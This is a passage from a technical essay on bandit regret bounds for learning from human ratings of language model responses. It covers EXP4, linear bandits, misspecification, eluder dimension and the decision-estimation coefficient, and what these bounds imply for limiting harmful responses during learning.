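The rate N + √T requires that almost every response be wrong, but most prompts to a language model have many acceptable answers. If up to s responses are acceptable, the √T term becomes √(sT). Only responses that some candidate might give count toward s, so s is at most N when each of the N policies gives one fixed response per prompt. But the candidates in any reasonable set would mostly answer ordinary prompts acceptably, so s would be close to N and the bound would again be of order √(NT).

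Language models also sample their responses at random, and two versions of one model often produce some of the same responses. Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback*, proved a regret bound for EXP4 that is smaller when the policies are more alike. Apart from a small additive term, the bound is of order √(𝒞T log N), where the capacity 𝒞 measures how far the policies' probabilities lie from those of their mixture. The capacity is 0 if all the policies are identical and at most min(K, N) − 1.

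If 1,000 policies behave identically 99% of the time and otherwise each give a different response, their capacity is 0.01 × 999, or about 10, and the bound for a million rounds falls from about 83,000 to about 8,300, before constants. However, the policies differ in only about 10,000 rounds, so regret couldn't exceed 10,000 anyway. In this example, the bound is informative only if the policies differ in more than about N ln N rounds. Overlap therefore lowers the regret without removing the linear dependence on N.

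Similar models can also overlap little on a long text, because small differences at each token compound. The capacity is based on the chi-squared divergence, Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − 1, which is 0 when the distributions P and Q are equal. If two models have a divergence of 0.01 at every token, their divergence over 500 tokens is 1.01^500 − 1, or about 144.

### When the best candidate is harmful

Total harm is the best candidate's harm plus the regret. Adding candidates cannot make the best one worse and may improve it, but it also raises the regret bound. For EXP3 run on policies over a million rounds, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the bound from about 6,800 to about 118,000. The larger set therefore gives a smaller upper bound on total harm only if its best policy does at least 0.11 less harm per round. With full information, an improvement of 0.0008 per round would be enough.

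Developers could make the comparator nearly harmless by including a policy that refuses every request. But if the score counted only harm, they could use that policy from the start and would have nothing to learn. The comparison is useful only when the score also penalises unhelpful answers, and low regret on such a mixed score allows some harm in exchange for helpfulness.

### Counting the policies of a neural network

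The natural class for a language model is every policy its network can express. A network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^(16 billion) possible settings. Many of them produce the same policy, but counting them all gives ln N of about 1.1 × 10^10. The full-information bound for a million rounds is then about 74 million, which is 74 times the worst case. The bound stays vacuous for the first 5.5 billion rounds. A service with a billion prompts a day would pass that point within a week, but nobody could supply the full-information feedback, which requires the harm of every possible response. The √(NT) bound for bandit feedback stays vacuous for the first N rounds, and N has 4.8 billion digits.

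This objection assumes that training could produce any setting of the parameters, but recent experiments suggest that reinforcement learning needs a far smaller class of policies. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) matched the accuracy of reinforcement-learning-trained models on two sets of mathematics problems while adjusting only 0.27–0.49% as many parameters. Even 0.3% of a billion-parameter model is three million parameters, so the full-information bound would still be vacuous for about the first 17 million rounds.

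Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further by training just 13 numbers that steer a model with 7.6 billion fixed parameters. The model's accuracy on school-level word problems rose from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so this class has at most 2^208 policies, about 4 × 10^62. Its full-information bound for a million rounds is about 8,500, less than 1% of the worst case. However, the best policy in a smaller class may be worse. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all the model's parameters raised it to 55.2%. These scores measure correct answers, and nobody knows whether so few parameters would also be enough to avoid harm.

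Even this class is far too large for the bandit bound, which would need more than 10^62 rounds. Morris and colleagues point out that a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, so singling out one of 2^208 policies takes at least 208 scores. The worst case takes far more because a test that succeeds with probability 1/N provides only about (log₂ N)/N bits.

Yet the 13-parameter model improved after about 90,000 scored answers. The finite-class bound allows each policy's harm to be unrelated to the others', but neural networks with similar parameters usually behave alike.

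## Linear rewards over learned embeddings

The simplest way to use the similarity between responses is to assume that reward is a linear function of an embedding. An embedding is a list of d numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar content usually have similar embeddings. If φ(x, y) is the embedding of response y to prompt x, the linear model assumes that

r(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + θ_dφ_d(x, y) = ⟨θ*, φ(x, y)⟩,

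where the weights θ* are the same for every prompt and response. The learner knows φ but not θ*. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, make this assumption for language models and suggest obtaining φ by removing the last layer of a trained network.

Each score now carries information about responses that the learner never gave. If scores contained no noise, the scores of d responses with linearly independent embeddings would determine θ*, and with it the reward of all 10^2349 possible 500-token texts. The ordinary bandit problem is the special case d = K, in which each response has its own coordinate and its score gives no information about the others. The assumption therefore helps only if d is much smaller than K.

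The comparator in this setting is the best response to each prompt, so a regret bound limits total harm directly if every prompt has some harmless response.

### An optimistic algorithm

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, analyse an algorithm called OFUL, for "optimism in the face of uncertainty". Other papers call it LinUCB. One round runs like this:

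1. The learner fits an estimate θ̂ to all past scores by least squares, with a small penalty λ‖θ‖² that keeps the weights from becoming too large.
2. It computes the matrix V = λI + Σ φφᵀ, where the sum runs over the embeddings of all past responses. V records how thoroughly those responses have covered each direction of the embedding space.
3. It forms a confidence ellipsoid, the set of all θ with (θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ β. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that past responses have covered often and wide in the others.
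4. A prompt arrives, and the learner gives the response with the largest value of ⟨θ̂, φ⟩ + √β · w, where w = √(φᵀV⁻¹φ). This is the highest reward that the response could have under any θ in the ellipsoid.
5. It observes the score of that response.

The term √β · w is a bonus for uncertainty. If λ is 1 and the learner has already given 99 responses with the same embedding, of length 1, then w is 0.1 for another such response. For an embedding of the same length in a direction the learner has never tried, w is 1, so the bonus is ten times as large. Because the learner explores actively, it will give a user a response that may well be harmful if the data still allow that response to be the best one. The regret bound includes the harm from all these trials.

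The argument works only if the ellipsoid really contains θ*. Textbook confidence regions for least squares do not guarantee this, because the learner's choice of response depends on earlier scores. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that several earlier papers overlooked the problem. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains θ* in every round if

√β = √λ · S + R√(2 ln(1/δ) + ln(det V / λ^d)).

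Here S is an upper limit on the length of θ*, and R limits the noise in the scores. For scores between 0 and 1, R = 1/2 is enough. The result holds for any sequence of prompts, so it still applies when users change what they ask for. But it requires θ* to stay fixed, so the raters' standards must not drift.

### Why the number of responses drops out

The regret proof in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), by the same three researchers, tracks the determinant of V. The steps are simplest when λ = 1 and the embeddings have norm at most 1.

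Suppose θ* is in the ellipsoid. The learner picked its response because, under some θ in the ellipsoid, the response's predicted reward is at least the best response's true reward. The round's regret is therefore at most this predicted reward minus the chosen response's true reward. Both θ and θ* lie within √β of the centre, so this difference is at most 2√β · w.

After each response, the determinant of V grows by the factor 1 + w². A response in an uncertain direction increases it a lot, and one in a familiar direction hardly at all. The determinant starts at 1 and can't exceed (1 + T/d)^d after T rounds. Taking logarithms, and using w² ≤ 2 ln(1 + w²) for w ≤ 1, gives

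Σ w² ≤ 2d ln(1 + T/d).

The learner can therefore be very uncertain in only a limited number of rounds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the w is at most √(T Σ w²), so

regret ≤ 2√β · √(2dT ln(1 + T/d)).

Since √β is of order √d up to logarithmic factors, the bound is of order d√T and does not depend on K. One factor of √d comes from the width of the ellipsoid and the other from the number of directions the learner has to explore.

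### The bound at realistic dimensions

The table shows how much the dimension matters. Its last column uses the full bound with S = 1, R = 1/2 and δ = 0.01.

| Dimension d | d√T for a million rounds | Rounds until d√T is below the worst case | Rounds until the full bound is below the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,000 (5% of rounds) | 2,500 | about 520,000 |
| 800 | 800,000 (80%) | 640,000 | about 210 million |
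| 4,096 | 4.1 million (vacuous) | about 17 million | about 7 billion |

At d = 50 and a million rounds, the rate d√T is 50,000, or 5% of the rounds, but the full bound, with constants and logarithms, is about 770,000. The published theorem has a constant of 4 where the steps above give 2√2, which makes its bound vacuous at a million rounds. A dimension of 4,096 is typical of the hidden layers of a language model, and at that dimension d√T alone is about 4.1 million.

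These numbers are still a vast improvement on 10^2349, and part of what remains is unavoidable. Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025), in *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids*, study the case in which the available embeddings fill an ellipsoid. They prove that for every algorithm there is some θ* with expected regret of at least

min(σd√T/16, BT/4),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and B is half the difference between the best and the worst reward. The second expression is the smaller one until T reaches (σd/4B)². If σ and B are both 1/2 and d is 4,096, this takes about a million rounds, and until then regret can be as high as an eighth of a unit per round whatever the learner does. Afterwards the lower limit grows like d√T, but with a much smaller constant than OFUL's bound.

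Lower bounds of this kind depend on the shape of the set of embeddings. Banerjee and Gopalan (2023), in *On the Minimax Regret for Linear Bandits*, observe that earlier results typically covered only a few shapes, and extend these results to ℓp balls, a family of rounded shapes. The embeddings of real texts form a finite set of unknown shape, so d√T may overstate the regret for them.

A short list of responses makes the problem easier. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives an algorithm with regret of order √(dT ln(KT)) when the same K responses are available in every round. With 16 responses, d = 4,096 and a million rounds, this is about 260,000, ignoring constant factors. If the list contains every text of 500 tokens, ln K is about 5,410, which is more than d, so the formula gives no improvement.

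### Learning from comparisons

The linear model also works with preferences between two responses. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, fit θ̂ to comparisons, add an uncertainty bonus as OFUL does, and query a rater only when the embeddings of the two responses differ in a direction that is still uncertain. If they query the rater every time, the regret is of order d√T. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the confidence region is about 5 times as wide as with direct scores, because a comparison between similar responses is noisy.

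If the best response to every prompt beats all worse ones by at least a known gap Δ, regret stays of order d²/Δ however long the run. With Δ = 0.01, that is about 250,000 for d = 50 and 1.7 billion for d = 4,096, ignoring logarithmic factors. The assumption is doubtful for text because, as Scheid and colleagues point out, the difference between two responses can be arbitrarily small.

This definition of regret also leaves out some of the harm. The algorithm compares its chosen response with a second one drawn uniformly from all possible responses. Only the chosen one counts towards regret, even though a user who sees both could be harmed by either. For free text, the second response would almost always be gibberish.

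Ji and colleagues also tested a practical version that uses the language model itself as the reward model. It slightly outperformed the standard method on public benchmarks with about half as many human comparisons. Measuring uncertainty can evidently reduce the number of labels needed, but the experiment used a fixed collection of responses and did not measure harm during learning.

Scheid and colleagues avoid exploring during deployment by collecting comparisons beforehand. They choose the pairs that reveal most about θ*, even if both responses are bad, and argue that nobody is harmed when a paid labeller reads a bad response. Their guarantee covers only the quality of the final choices on the collected prompts, not on prompts that users send later.

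### Searching for the best response

OFUL must find the response with the highest optimistic value among all K. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that this search is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is sure to stay fast as the problem grows. They reduce the work by updating the optimistic weights only when the determinant of V has grown by a constant factor, which cut computation about 350-fold in a two-dimensional experiment. Every new prompt still requires searching for the highest-scoring response under the current weights. Zhang and colleagues found a fast algorithm that matches their lower bound up to a constant factor, but only for embeddings that fill an ellipsoid.

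*Contextual Bandits with Large Action Spaces* (Zhu, Foster and colleagues, 2022) separates the search over responses from the learning. Its algorithm, SpannerIGW, assumes an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that takes any direction θ and returns the response y with the largest ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩. The paper also replaces the fixed weights θ* with a function g(x) of the prompt, which can be a neural network. The embedding φ is still known and fixed.

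The algorithm explores over a barycentric spanner, a set of d responses whose embeddings can be combined to give the embedding of any other response, with no coefficient larger than a constant C. In two dimensions, two responses whose embeddings are long and point in different directions would do. If the learner can predict the rewards of the spanner accurately, linearity ensures that it can predict all the others too. A round has four steps:

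1. The network predicts the weights for the new prompt, and the oracle finds the response with the highest predicted reward.
2. The algorithm shrinks the embeddings of responses with low predicted reward and finds a spanner for the shrunken embeddings.
3. It samples either the predicted best response or a member of the spanner, and the probability of a member falls as its predicted reward falls further below the best.
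4. The network learns from the score of the sampled response.

Regret is of order d√(T · E), where E measures the network's excess prediction error over the whole run. For a simple linear model, E is of order d ln T, so regret grows like d^1.5 √T, and the practical search adds another factor of √d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this rate gives a regret of about 354,000 over a million rounds at d = 50. At d = 4,096, it is vacuous for the first 69 billion rounds.

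Running time and memory are independent of K if the oracle is fast. But the algorithm makes on the order of d³ oracle calls for each prompt, which is about 125,000 at d = 50 and 69 billion at d = 4,096. For a fixed list of documents, the oracle is a standard database search for the largest inner product. For free text, it would have to find the token sequence whose embedding has the largest inner product with an arbitrary vector. The embedding is a complicated function of the whole sequence, and no fast method for this search is known. Developers could instead sample many responses from the model and keep the best, as the later algorithm SpannerSampling does in a more refined way, but this finds only responses that the model already gives with reasonable probability.

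A good oracle would also create a risk, because a spanner consists of responses with extreme embeddings. If harm corresponds to a direction in the embedding space, some of these responses may be among the most harmful texts that exist. SpannerIGW makes them unlikely only after the network has learned to predict low rewards for them.

Zhu and colleagues tested SpannerIGW on identifying which of 14,031 concepts a passage refers to, using 50-dimensional embeddings. Across 2.8 million rounds, it chose the right concept 1.1% to 1.2% of the time, slightly more often than a comparable algorithm that treats all options as unrelated. A supervised model, which is given the correct answer every time, reached 3.7%. Even with useful embeddings, the learner with bandit feedback succeeded about a third as often as the one with full information.

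Another test is relevant to text, where many responses are paraphrases. In a version with 311 concepts, the researchers added 1,024 copies of one option. The algorithm without embeddings wasted rounds exploring the copies, and its success rate fell from about 12% to about 8%. SpannerIGW's results did not change. A simpler variant also handled 2.8 million product tags with 800-dimensional embeddings. In all these tests, the options came from a fixed list.

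### When rewards are not exactly linear

Real rewards will not be exactly linear in any embedding. Let ε be the largest difference, over all responses, between the true reward and the prediction of the best linear model. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the regret of their algorithm for a fixed list of responses is at most a constant times

√(dT ln(KT)) + εT√d ln T.

The second term is linear in T. Ignoring logarithms, it exceeds the rate d√T after about d/ε² rounds. For d = 50 and ε = 0.01, that is 500,000 rounds, and the term allows an average of 0.07 units of regret per round. For d = 4,096 and the same ε, it allows 0.64.

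The factor √d arises because a d-dimensional space has room for far more than d embeddings that are almost perpendicular to one another. Suppose that one response has reward γ and all the others have reward 0, as in the combination lock. A linear model whose weights are γ times the embedding of the good response predicts γ for it and nearly 0 for the rest, with an error of at most ε on every response. The learner still receives only zeros until it happens to try the good response, so rewards can be linear to within ε and still form a combination lock.

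With K responses, this construction works for γ up to ε√((d − 1)/(8 ln K)). If d is 4,096 and there are just over two million responses, γ can reach about 5.9ε. For every learner, some problem of this kind then gives an expected regret of at least 5.9ε per round over a million rounds, or 59,000 in total when ε is 0.01. Varying the prompts does not make the problem easier. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) cites a lower bound of order d√T + ε√d · T for linear contextual bandits, and attributes the second term to misspecification.

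For limiting harm, a term linear in T is much worse than a large constant in front of √T, because it allows the same regret per round no matter how long the system runs. More feedback doesn't shrink this term, because even the best linear model would still be wrong by ε. With d = 50 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee for a service with a billion prompts a day would allow at least 70 million units of regret every day. Developers then can't reach Christiano's goal of regret proportional to √T unless they improve the embedding as the service grows.

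A smaller embedding does not solve the problem by itself. Compressing 4,096 dimensions to 50 reduces √d from 64 to about 7, but it discards information, which may increase the error ε. If ε rises more than ninefold, the linear term increases.

OFUL itself can do much worse. In an example by Lattimore and colleagues, the learner has no choice of response in the first half of the run, and every response it gives has a very short embedding. Errors of size ε are large relative to these embeddings, so the estimated weights have the wrong signs. In the second half, the learner must choose between a response with reward 1/2 and one with reward 0 whose embedding is all zeros. It picks the zero-reward response in every round, and since a zero embedding provides no information about θ*, it never corrects its estimate. Its regret is about T/4 in a long enough run, however small ε is.

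A larger uncertainty bonus prevents this failure, but calculating it requires knowing ε. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* gives an algorithm that doesn't need ε, and its regret bound depends on the average error over the prompts that arrive instead of the worst-case error. The bound still contains a term linear in T.

Outside these worst cases, regret can be sublinear even when the linear model is wrong. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies a "robust region" of reward functions where this holds for OFUL and for a simpler method that occasionally tries a random response. To use this result to bound harm, developers would have to show that the true rewards lie in that region.

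### Evidence about language model embeddings

How useful all these bounds are for language models depends on how small ε is for real embeddings. Scheid and colleagues assume it is zero and do not test this. Zhu and colleagues report that their linear model suited language-model embeddings well, and their variant for 2.8 million tags earned more than twice the reward of an earlier method on the same data. These results are evidence that embeddings help a learner generalise, but they don't measure the largest error.

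Ordinary tests of a reward model cannot measure ε either. They compare predictions with human ratings on a sample of responses, which gives an average error for responses of that kind. One badly misjudged response among billions can determine ε while barely changing that average. In supervised learning the average error is the right quantity, and Lattimore and colleagues point out that approximation error then has no extra factor of √d. A bandit learner, however, searches for the response with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to find responses whose reward the model overestimates.

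The theory also requires the embedding to be fixed in advance, but fine-tuning a language model changes its hidden layers and therefore its embeddings. Developers could store all past responses and recompute their embeddings after each update, but the proof would no longer hold. The determinant of V might shrink, and the new embeddings would depend on the noise in earlier scores, which would invalidate the confidence ellipsoid. Taking the embeddings from a frozen copy of the reference model avoids both problems. The error ε then depends on what that model had learned before anyone scored its responses, so later training of the policy cannot reduce it.

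## Measuring difficulty for general reward classes

In practice, reward models are neural networks whose predictions need not be linear in any fixed embedding. A more general theory assumes only that the true reward function belongs to a known class of N candidate functions, each of which assigns a mean reward to every prompt and response. Theorists call this assumption realizability.

With full-information feedback, the size of the class, N, enters regret bounds only through ln N. With bandit feedback, ln N is a poor measure of how hard the problem is. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example, equivalent to the combination lock, with K candidate reward functions. The i-th gives response i a mean reward of 1 and every other response 1/2. For texts of 500 tokens, ln N is only about 5,410, but every learner has regret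 of order K or T, whichever is smaller. The difficulty depends on how much a learner can infer about other responses from the score of one, and researchers have proposed two main ways to measure this.

### The eluder dimension

The eluder dimension, introduced by Russo and Van Roy in 2013, measures how many times in a row a new response can surprise a learner that already knows the scores of all earlier ones. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) restates their definition. A response is ε-dependent on a list of earlier responses if any two candidate reward functions whose squared differences on the list add up to at most ε² also differ by at most ε on the new response. Otherwise it is ε-independent, and the earlier scores do not determine its reward to within ε. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which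 every response is ε′-independent of those before it, for some ε′ of at least ε. When prompts vary, the sequence consists of prompt-response pairs.

For a linear class, d suitable scores determine all the rewards, so the eluder dimension is close to d. Its exact order is d ln(1/ε), and *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) includes a proof that it cannot be smaller.

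Suppose that one of K responses has reward 1, the others have reward 0, and there is one candidate for each response that could be the rewarded one. If the last response is rewarded, a learner that tries the responses in order sees only zeros until it reaches that one. Before each trial, the candidate that rewards the next response still fits all the scores so far. Each of the first K − 1 responses is therefore independent of the ones before it, and the eluder dimension is K − 1.

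### From surprises to regret

Foster and Rakhlin analyse an optimistic learner that extends OFUL to any finite class. It keeps every candidate whose total squared error on past scores is within 8 ln(N/δ) of the lowest. It then gives the response with the highest reward under any remaining candidate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function always remains. Regret in a round is then at most the width, which is the largest amount by which a remaining candidate overestimates the chosen response's reward.

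The proof limits how often the width can be large:

1. With β² = 8 ln(N/δ), every remaining candidate has a total squared difference of at most 4β² from the true function on the past responses.
2. If the width exceeds α, some remaining candidate is wrong by more than α on the new response. On any group of earlier responses that the new one depends on, the squared errors of this candidate must add up to at least α². There can be at most 4β²/α² such groups without overlap.
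3. In a long enough list of responses with large widths, some response depends on many separate groups, because no group of mutually surprising responses can be longer than the eluder dimension.

The width can therefore exceed α in at most (4β²/α² + 1) × dimension rounds. Adding up the widths gives regret of order

√(dimension × T × ln(N/δ)),

where the dimension is measured at ε = 1/√T. The constant in the proof is about 13.

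For a linear class, a fine grid of weights has ln N of order d ln T, so the rate is d√T up to logarithmic factors, the same as OFUL's. When only one of K responses is rewarded, the rate is √(KT ln K), no better than EXP3's. Li and colleagues show that the dimension never exceeds K or N − 1 under a variant of the definition that compares each candidate only with the true function. For N reward functions, the rate is therefore never worse than that of EXP3 run on N policies.

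Some nonlinear classes are also easy. If the reward is an increasing curve applied to a linear function, and the slope of the curve lies between μ and L, the known bound on the dimension grows by a factor of (L/μ)². For the Bradley–Terry curve σ, this factor is only 1.6 for inputs between −1 and 1, but about 30 million for inputs between −10 and 10, because the curve is almost flat at both ends of that range. Li and colleagues left open whether the factor is necessary.

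They also found a reward class that is far from linear but has small eluder dimension. Suppose that each text has d yes-or-no features and that its reward depends on whether it has an odd or even number of the features in a secret subset. The eluder dimension is at most d, because these functions are linear in arithmetic modulo 2. With 100 features there are 2^100 candidate reward functions, but the rate is vacuous only for about the first 7,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Representing the same rewards as an increasing function of a linear function would take an embedding of about 10^15 dimensions.

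### Neural reward functions

Neural networks behave very differently. A ReLU unit, one of their standard building blocks, computes max(0, ⟨θ, φ⟩ + b) from an embedding φ with weights θ and an offset b. If R limits the size of the weights and the offset, Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of a single unit is at least

(R/4ε)^(d/2).

The proof places many embeddings on a sphere so that no two are close together. For each of these points, some setting of the unit gives a positive reward there and 0 at all the others. A learner that has seen zeros at all the other points therefore cannot tell whether the remaining one is rewarded. The number of such points that fit on the sphere grows exponentially with its dimension d. With R = 2 and ε = 0.1, the lower limit is about 3 × 10^17 for d = 50 and more than 10^1431 for d = 4,096.

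The problem here is hard for any algorithm, so the large eluder dimension is not just a sign of a loose bound. Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for some rewards of this type, any algorithm needs on the order of (1/ε)^(d−2) scores to find a nearly optimal response. One of their examples is a single artificial neuron, with reward max(0, ⟨θ, φ⟩ − 0.9). In 50 dimensions, this reward is positive on only about 10^−19 of the sphere. Everywhere else the learner sees zeros, which give no more guidance than a wrong guess at a combination lock.

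A rich reward class can also slow learning when the true reward is simple. Dong and colleagues consider a reward that is exactly linear and a learner whose candidates are all two-layer networks of a certain width. An optimistic learner then needs exponentially many trials, because it keeps testing actions that some candidate wrongly predicts will have high reward, and each test rules out only a tiny share of the candidates.

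These results carry over to transformers, the networks behind language models, under two conditions. The first is that the transformer reward class includes every function that one ReLU unit can compute from a d-dimensional embedding. Its eluder dimension is then at least as large as the unit's, because adding functions to a class never lowers its eluder dimension. Many transformers use smoother units, but Dong and colleagues note that a smoothed ReLU can be just as hard. The second condition is that the embeddings of possible responses are spread over the whole sphere. In practice, real texts may occupy only a small part of the sphere, and training may reach only some settings of the weights.

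Nobody knows the eluder dimension of a real language model's reward class. For an unrestricted transformer, the worst-case bound does not usefully limit harm, although the rewards people give may be much easier to learn. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) prove in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* that a penalty for moving away from the starting model can remove the eluder dimension from the bound.

Dong and colleagues suggest a weaker comparator instead, an approximate local maximum. This is a response that small changes cannot improve much. For two-layer networks, their algorithm has regret of order T^(3/4) against this comparator, regardless of the dimension of the responses. The result requires scores without noise and responses that vary continuously, so it doesn't apply directly to human ratings of text. A local maximum can also be a harmful response if all its close variants are worse.

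### The decision-estimation coefficient

The eluder dimension counts every possible surprise, including those that a sensible learner could avoid. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, proposed a measure that allows for the best possible way of exploring, the decision-estimation coefficient. In the version that Foster and Rakhlin use for bandit feedback, the learner has an estimate f̂ of the reward function, and the coefficient is

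dec_γ(f̂) = min over p, max over f, of E[f(y_f) − f(y) − γ(f(y) − f̂(y))²].

The learner picks the probabilities p from which it draws its response y. An opponent then picks the true reward function f from the class, and y_f is the best response under f. The first two terms give the learner's regret. The squared difference measures how much the score of y would reveal about the error in the estimate. The number γ sets how much regret this information offsets. With γ = 100, discovering an error of 0.1 offsets one unit of regret. The coefficient of the whole class is the value under the estimate that is worst for the learner.

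If the coefficient is small, the learner can always choose probabilities that lead either to little regret or to a lot of information. By definition, its expected regret in a round is at most the coefficient plus γ times the expected squared error of its estimate on the response it gives. Adding up the rounds gives

regret ≤ T · dec_γ + γ · Est,

where Est is the total expected squared error over the run. The first term is the price of exploration. The second depends only on how well the learner predicts the rewards of its own responses, which is an ordinary prediction problem. A weighted average of the candidates, with weights like those of Hedge, keeps Est to order ln N.

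For K responses with unrelated rewards, the coefficient is exactly (K − 1)/(4γ). If we take Est to be ln N, ignoring its constant, the bound is T(K − 1)/(4γ) + γ ln N. At the best γ this equals √((K − 1)T ln N), which matches the familiar rate √(KT ln N) up to a constant factor. The number of different prompts doesn't appear in the bound, because the learner can solve the same problem separately for each prompt that arrives.

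### Inverse-gap weighting

A simple formula gives the best probabilities for K unrelated responses. Let gap(y) be the difference between the highest predicted reward and the predicted reward of y. Inverse-gap weighting, which Abe and Long introduced in 1999, gives response y with probability

p(y) = 1 / (λ + 4γ · gap(y)),

where λ is a number between 1 and K that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With predicted rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and γ = 25, the probabilities are about 89%, 9% and 2%. The learner still tries the responses that look worse, but less often the worse they look.

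To see why this works, suppose that the true reward of some response y is higher than its estimate by Δ. The learner loses up to Δ − gap(y) per round compared with always giving y. But it gives y with probability p(y), and so gains information worth γp(y)Δ² per round on average. For any Δ, Δ − γp(y)Δ² is at most 1/(4γp(y)), which equals λ/(4γ) + gap(y) by the formula for p(y). Subtracting gap(y) shows that the loss minus the value of the information is at most λ/(4γ) for every response. Trying responses that look worse adds a loss of (K − λ)/(4γ). The total is K/(4γ), which a more careful calculation lowers to (K − 1)/(4γ).

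Foster and Rakhlin's algorithm SquareCB combines this rule with any method for predicting rewards. EXP4 has the same rate for N policies and does not need realizability, so SquareCB's advantage is mainly computational. EXP4 keeps a weight for every policy, whereas SquareCB updates one prediction model and calculates K predicted rewards per round. Foster and Rakhlin report that Uber, Adyen and Expedia have used SquareCB or its weighting rule. SpannerIGW, the algorithm for linear rewards in the previous section, applies the same idea to a spanner instead of the complete list of actions.

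### Hidden peaks and hidden pits

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose that one unknown response among K has reward 0 and all the others have reward 1. The eluder dimension is K − 1, just as it is for one rewarded response, because each new response could still be the bad one. But a learner doesn't have to find the bad response to do well, whereas it would have to find a single rewarded one. If it picks responses uniformly at random, its expected regret is only 1/K per round, so the decision-estimation coefficient is at most 1/K for every γ.

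Foster and Rakhlin give a similar example with neural networks. If the reward is 1 minus the output of a ReLU unit, the eluder dimension still grows at least as fast as e^d, which is about 5 × 10^21 for d = 50. The coefficient is only of order d⁴/γ, up to logarithms, because such a reward is concave and has no isolated peaks. Learning is therefore comparatively easy, but still slow. At d = 50, d⁴ is 6.25 million, so the resulting rate is vacuous for at least that many rounds.

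In the example with a hidden pit, an optimistic learner also does well, and only its bound is bad. Foster and Rakhlin describe another case, in which the optimistic learner itself fails. In a language-model version of this case, there are a million prompts, each with two possible responses. Declining always has reward 1/2, and complying always has reward 0. But for each prompt, one candidate function predicts that complying has reward 1 on that prompt alone. Nothing the learner sees on other prompts can rule this candidate out. The optimistic learner therefore complies the first time it sees each prompt, and if every prompt comes up once, it gives a million harmful responses with a total regret of 500,000.

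SquareCB predicts with an average over all the candidates. Only one of about a million candidates predicts a reward for complying with any given prompt, so the average prediction is close to 0. With γ set for a million rounds, the learner complies about 0.4% of the time, producing about 3,700 harmful responses and a regret of about 1,850. It still explores throughout the run. An optimistic rule is therefore a poor choice for limiting harm when the class contains many unlikely ways a bad response might turn out to be good.

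Optimism can also lead a learner to explore too little. Foster and Rakhlin add log₂ K special responses to an ordinary bandit problem with K numbered options. The score of each special response reveals one binary digit of the best option's number, but a special response never earns a higher reward than an ordinary one. The optimistic learner therefore never gives a special response, and its regret is of order √(KT). The coefficient is of order log₂(K)/γ, because a better learner would first read off the digits. For 500-token texts, about 7,800 special responses would be enough to identify the best of 10^2349 possible texts. A clarifying question can play a similar role in a conversation, since it may reveal how to solve the task without solving it.

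The coefficient is never much worse than the eluder dimension. Foster and Rakhlin state that it is at most of order dimension/γ, apart from logarithms and a small term for accuracy. A large coefficient also implies that learning is hard, because Foster and colleagues prove lower bounds on every algorithm's regret in terms of it. For the hidden peak of a ReLU unit, their bound is of order 2^d, or about 10^15 for d = 50. The lower bounds are sometimes below the best achievable rate. For linear rewards they give √(dT), while the true rate is d√T. The estimation error Est appears only in the upper bound, a gap that *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) leaves open while improving other parts of the theory.

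### Realizability and estimation error

Both measures describe a class that is assumed to contain the true reward function. Choosing a very large class makes this assumption more plausible but weakens the bounds. Suppose developers assume only that similar responses have similar rewards, so that two rewards never differ by more than the distance between the responses' embeddings. The best possible regret over T rounds is then of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d is the dimension of the embeddings. With d = 50, it takes about 10^52 rounds to bring the average regret down to 0.1, ignoring constants.

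A large class also raises the estimation error. When the learner chooses between only two responses, the decision-estimation coefficient is tiny. But if N counts every setting of a billion-parameter network, the rate √(T ln N) is still vacuous for the first 11 billion rounds.

Counting parameters may greatly overstate this error, but the regret inequality also holds for the actual error. If the average squared error on the learner's own responses is e, inverse-gap weighting with the best γ has an average regret of at most √((K − 1)e) per round. When predictions are typically wrong by 0.1, the bound is 0.1 per round with two responses and about 0.995, almost the worst case, with 100.

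For a fixed list of responses, this version of the bound doesn't require realizability. But if no candidate is correct, regret can grow in proportion to T, as it can when rewards are not exactly linear. Developers would also have to measure the error against true mean rewards, which they see only through noisy ratings. The error could also rise at any time as users' prompts change.

### The cost of choosing a response

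A small dimension or coefficient limits the number of scores a learner needs, but it doesn't limit the computing time. The optimistic learner faces the same kind of search as OFUL, but over all remaining candidates as well as all responses. In every round, the general algorithm based on the coefficient has to solve a game over all probability distributions on responses and all candidate functions. Inverse-gap weighting avoids that game but needs a predicted reward for each of the K responses, and Zhu and colleagues point out that its computing time and data needs both grow linearly with K. Even if the learner knew the true network, finding its highest-scoring input would be intractable in general.

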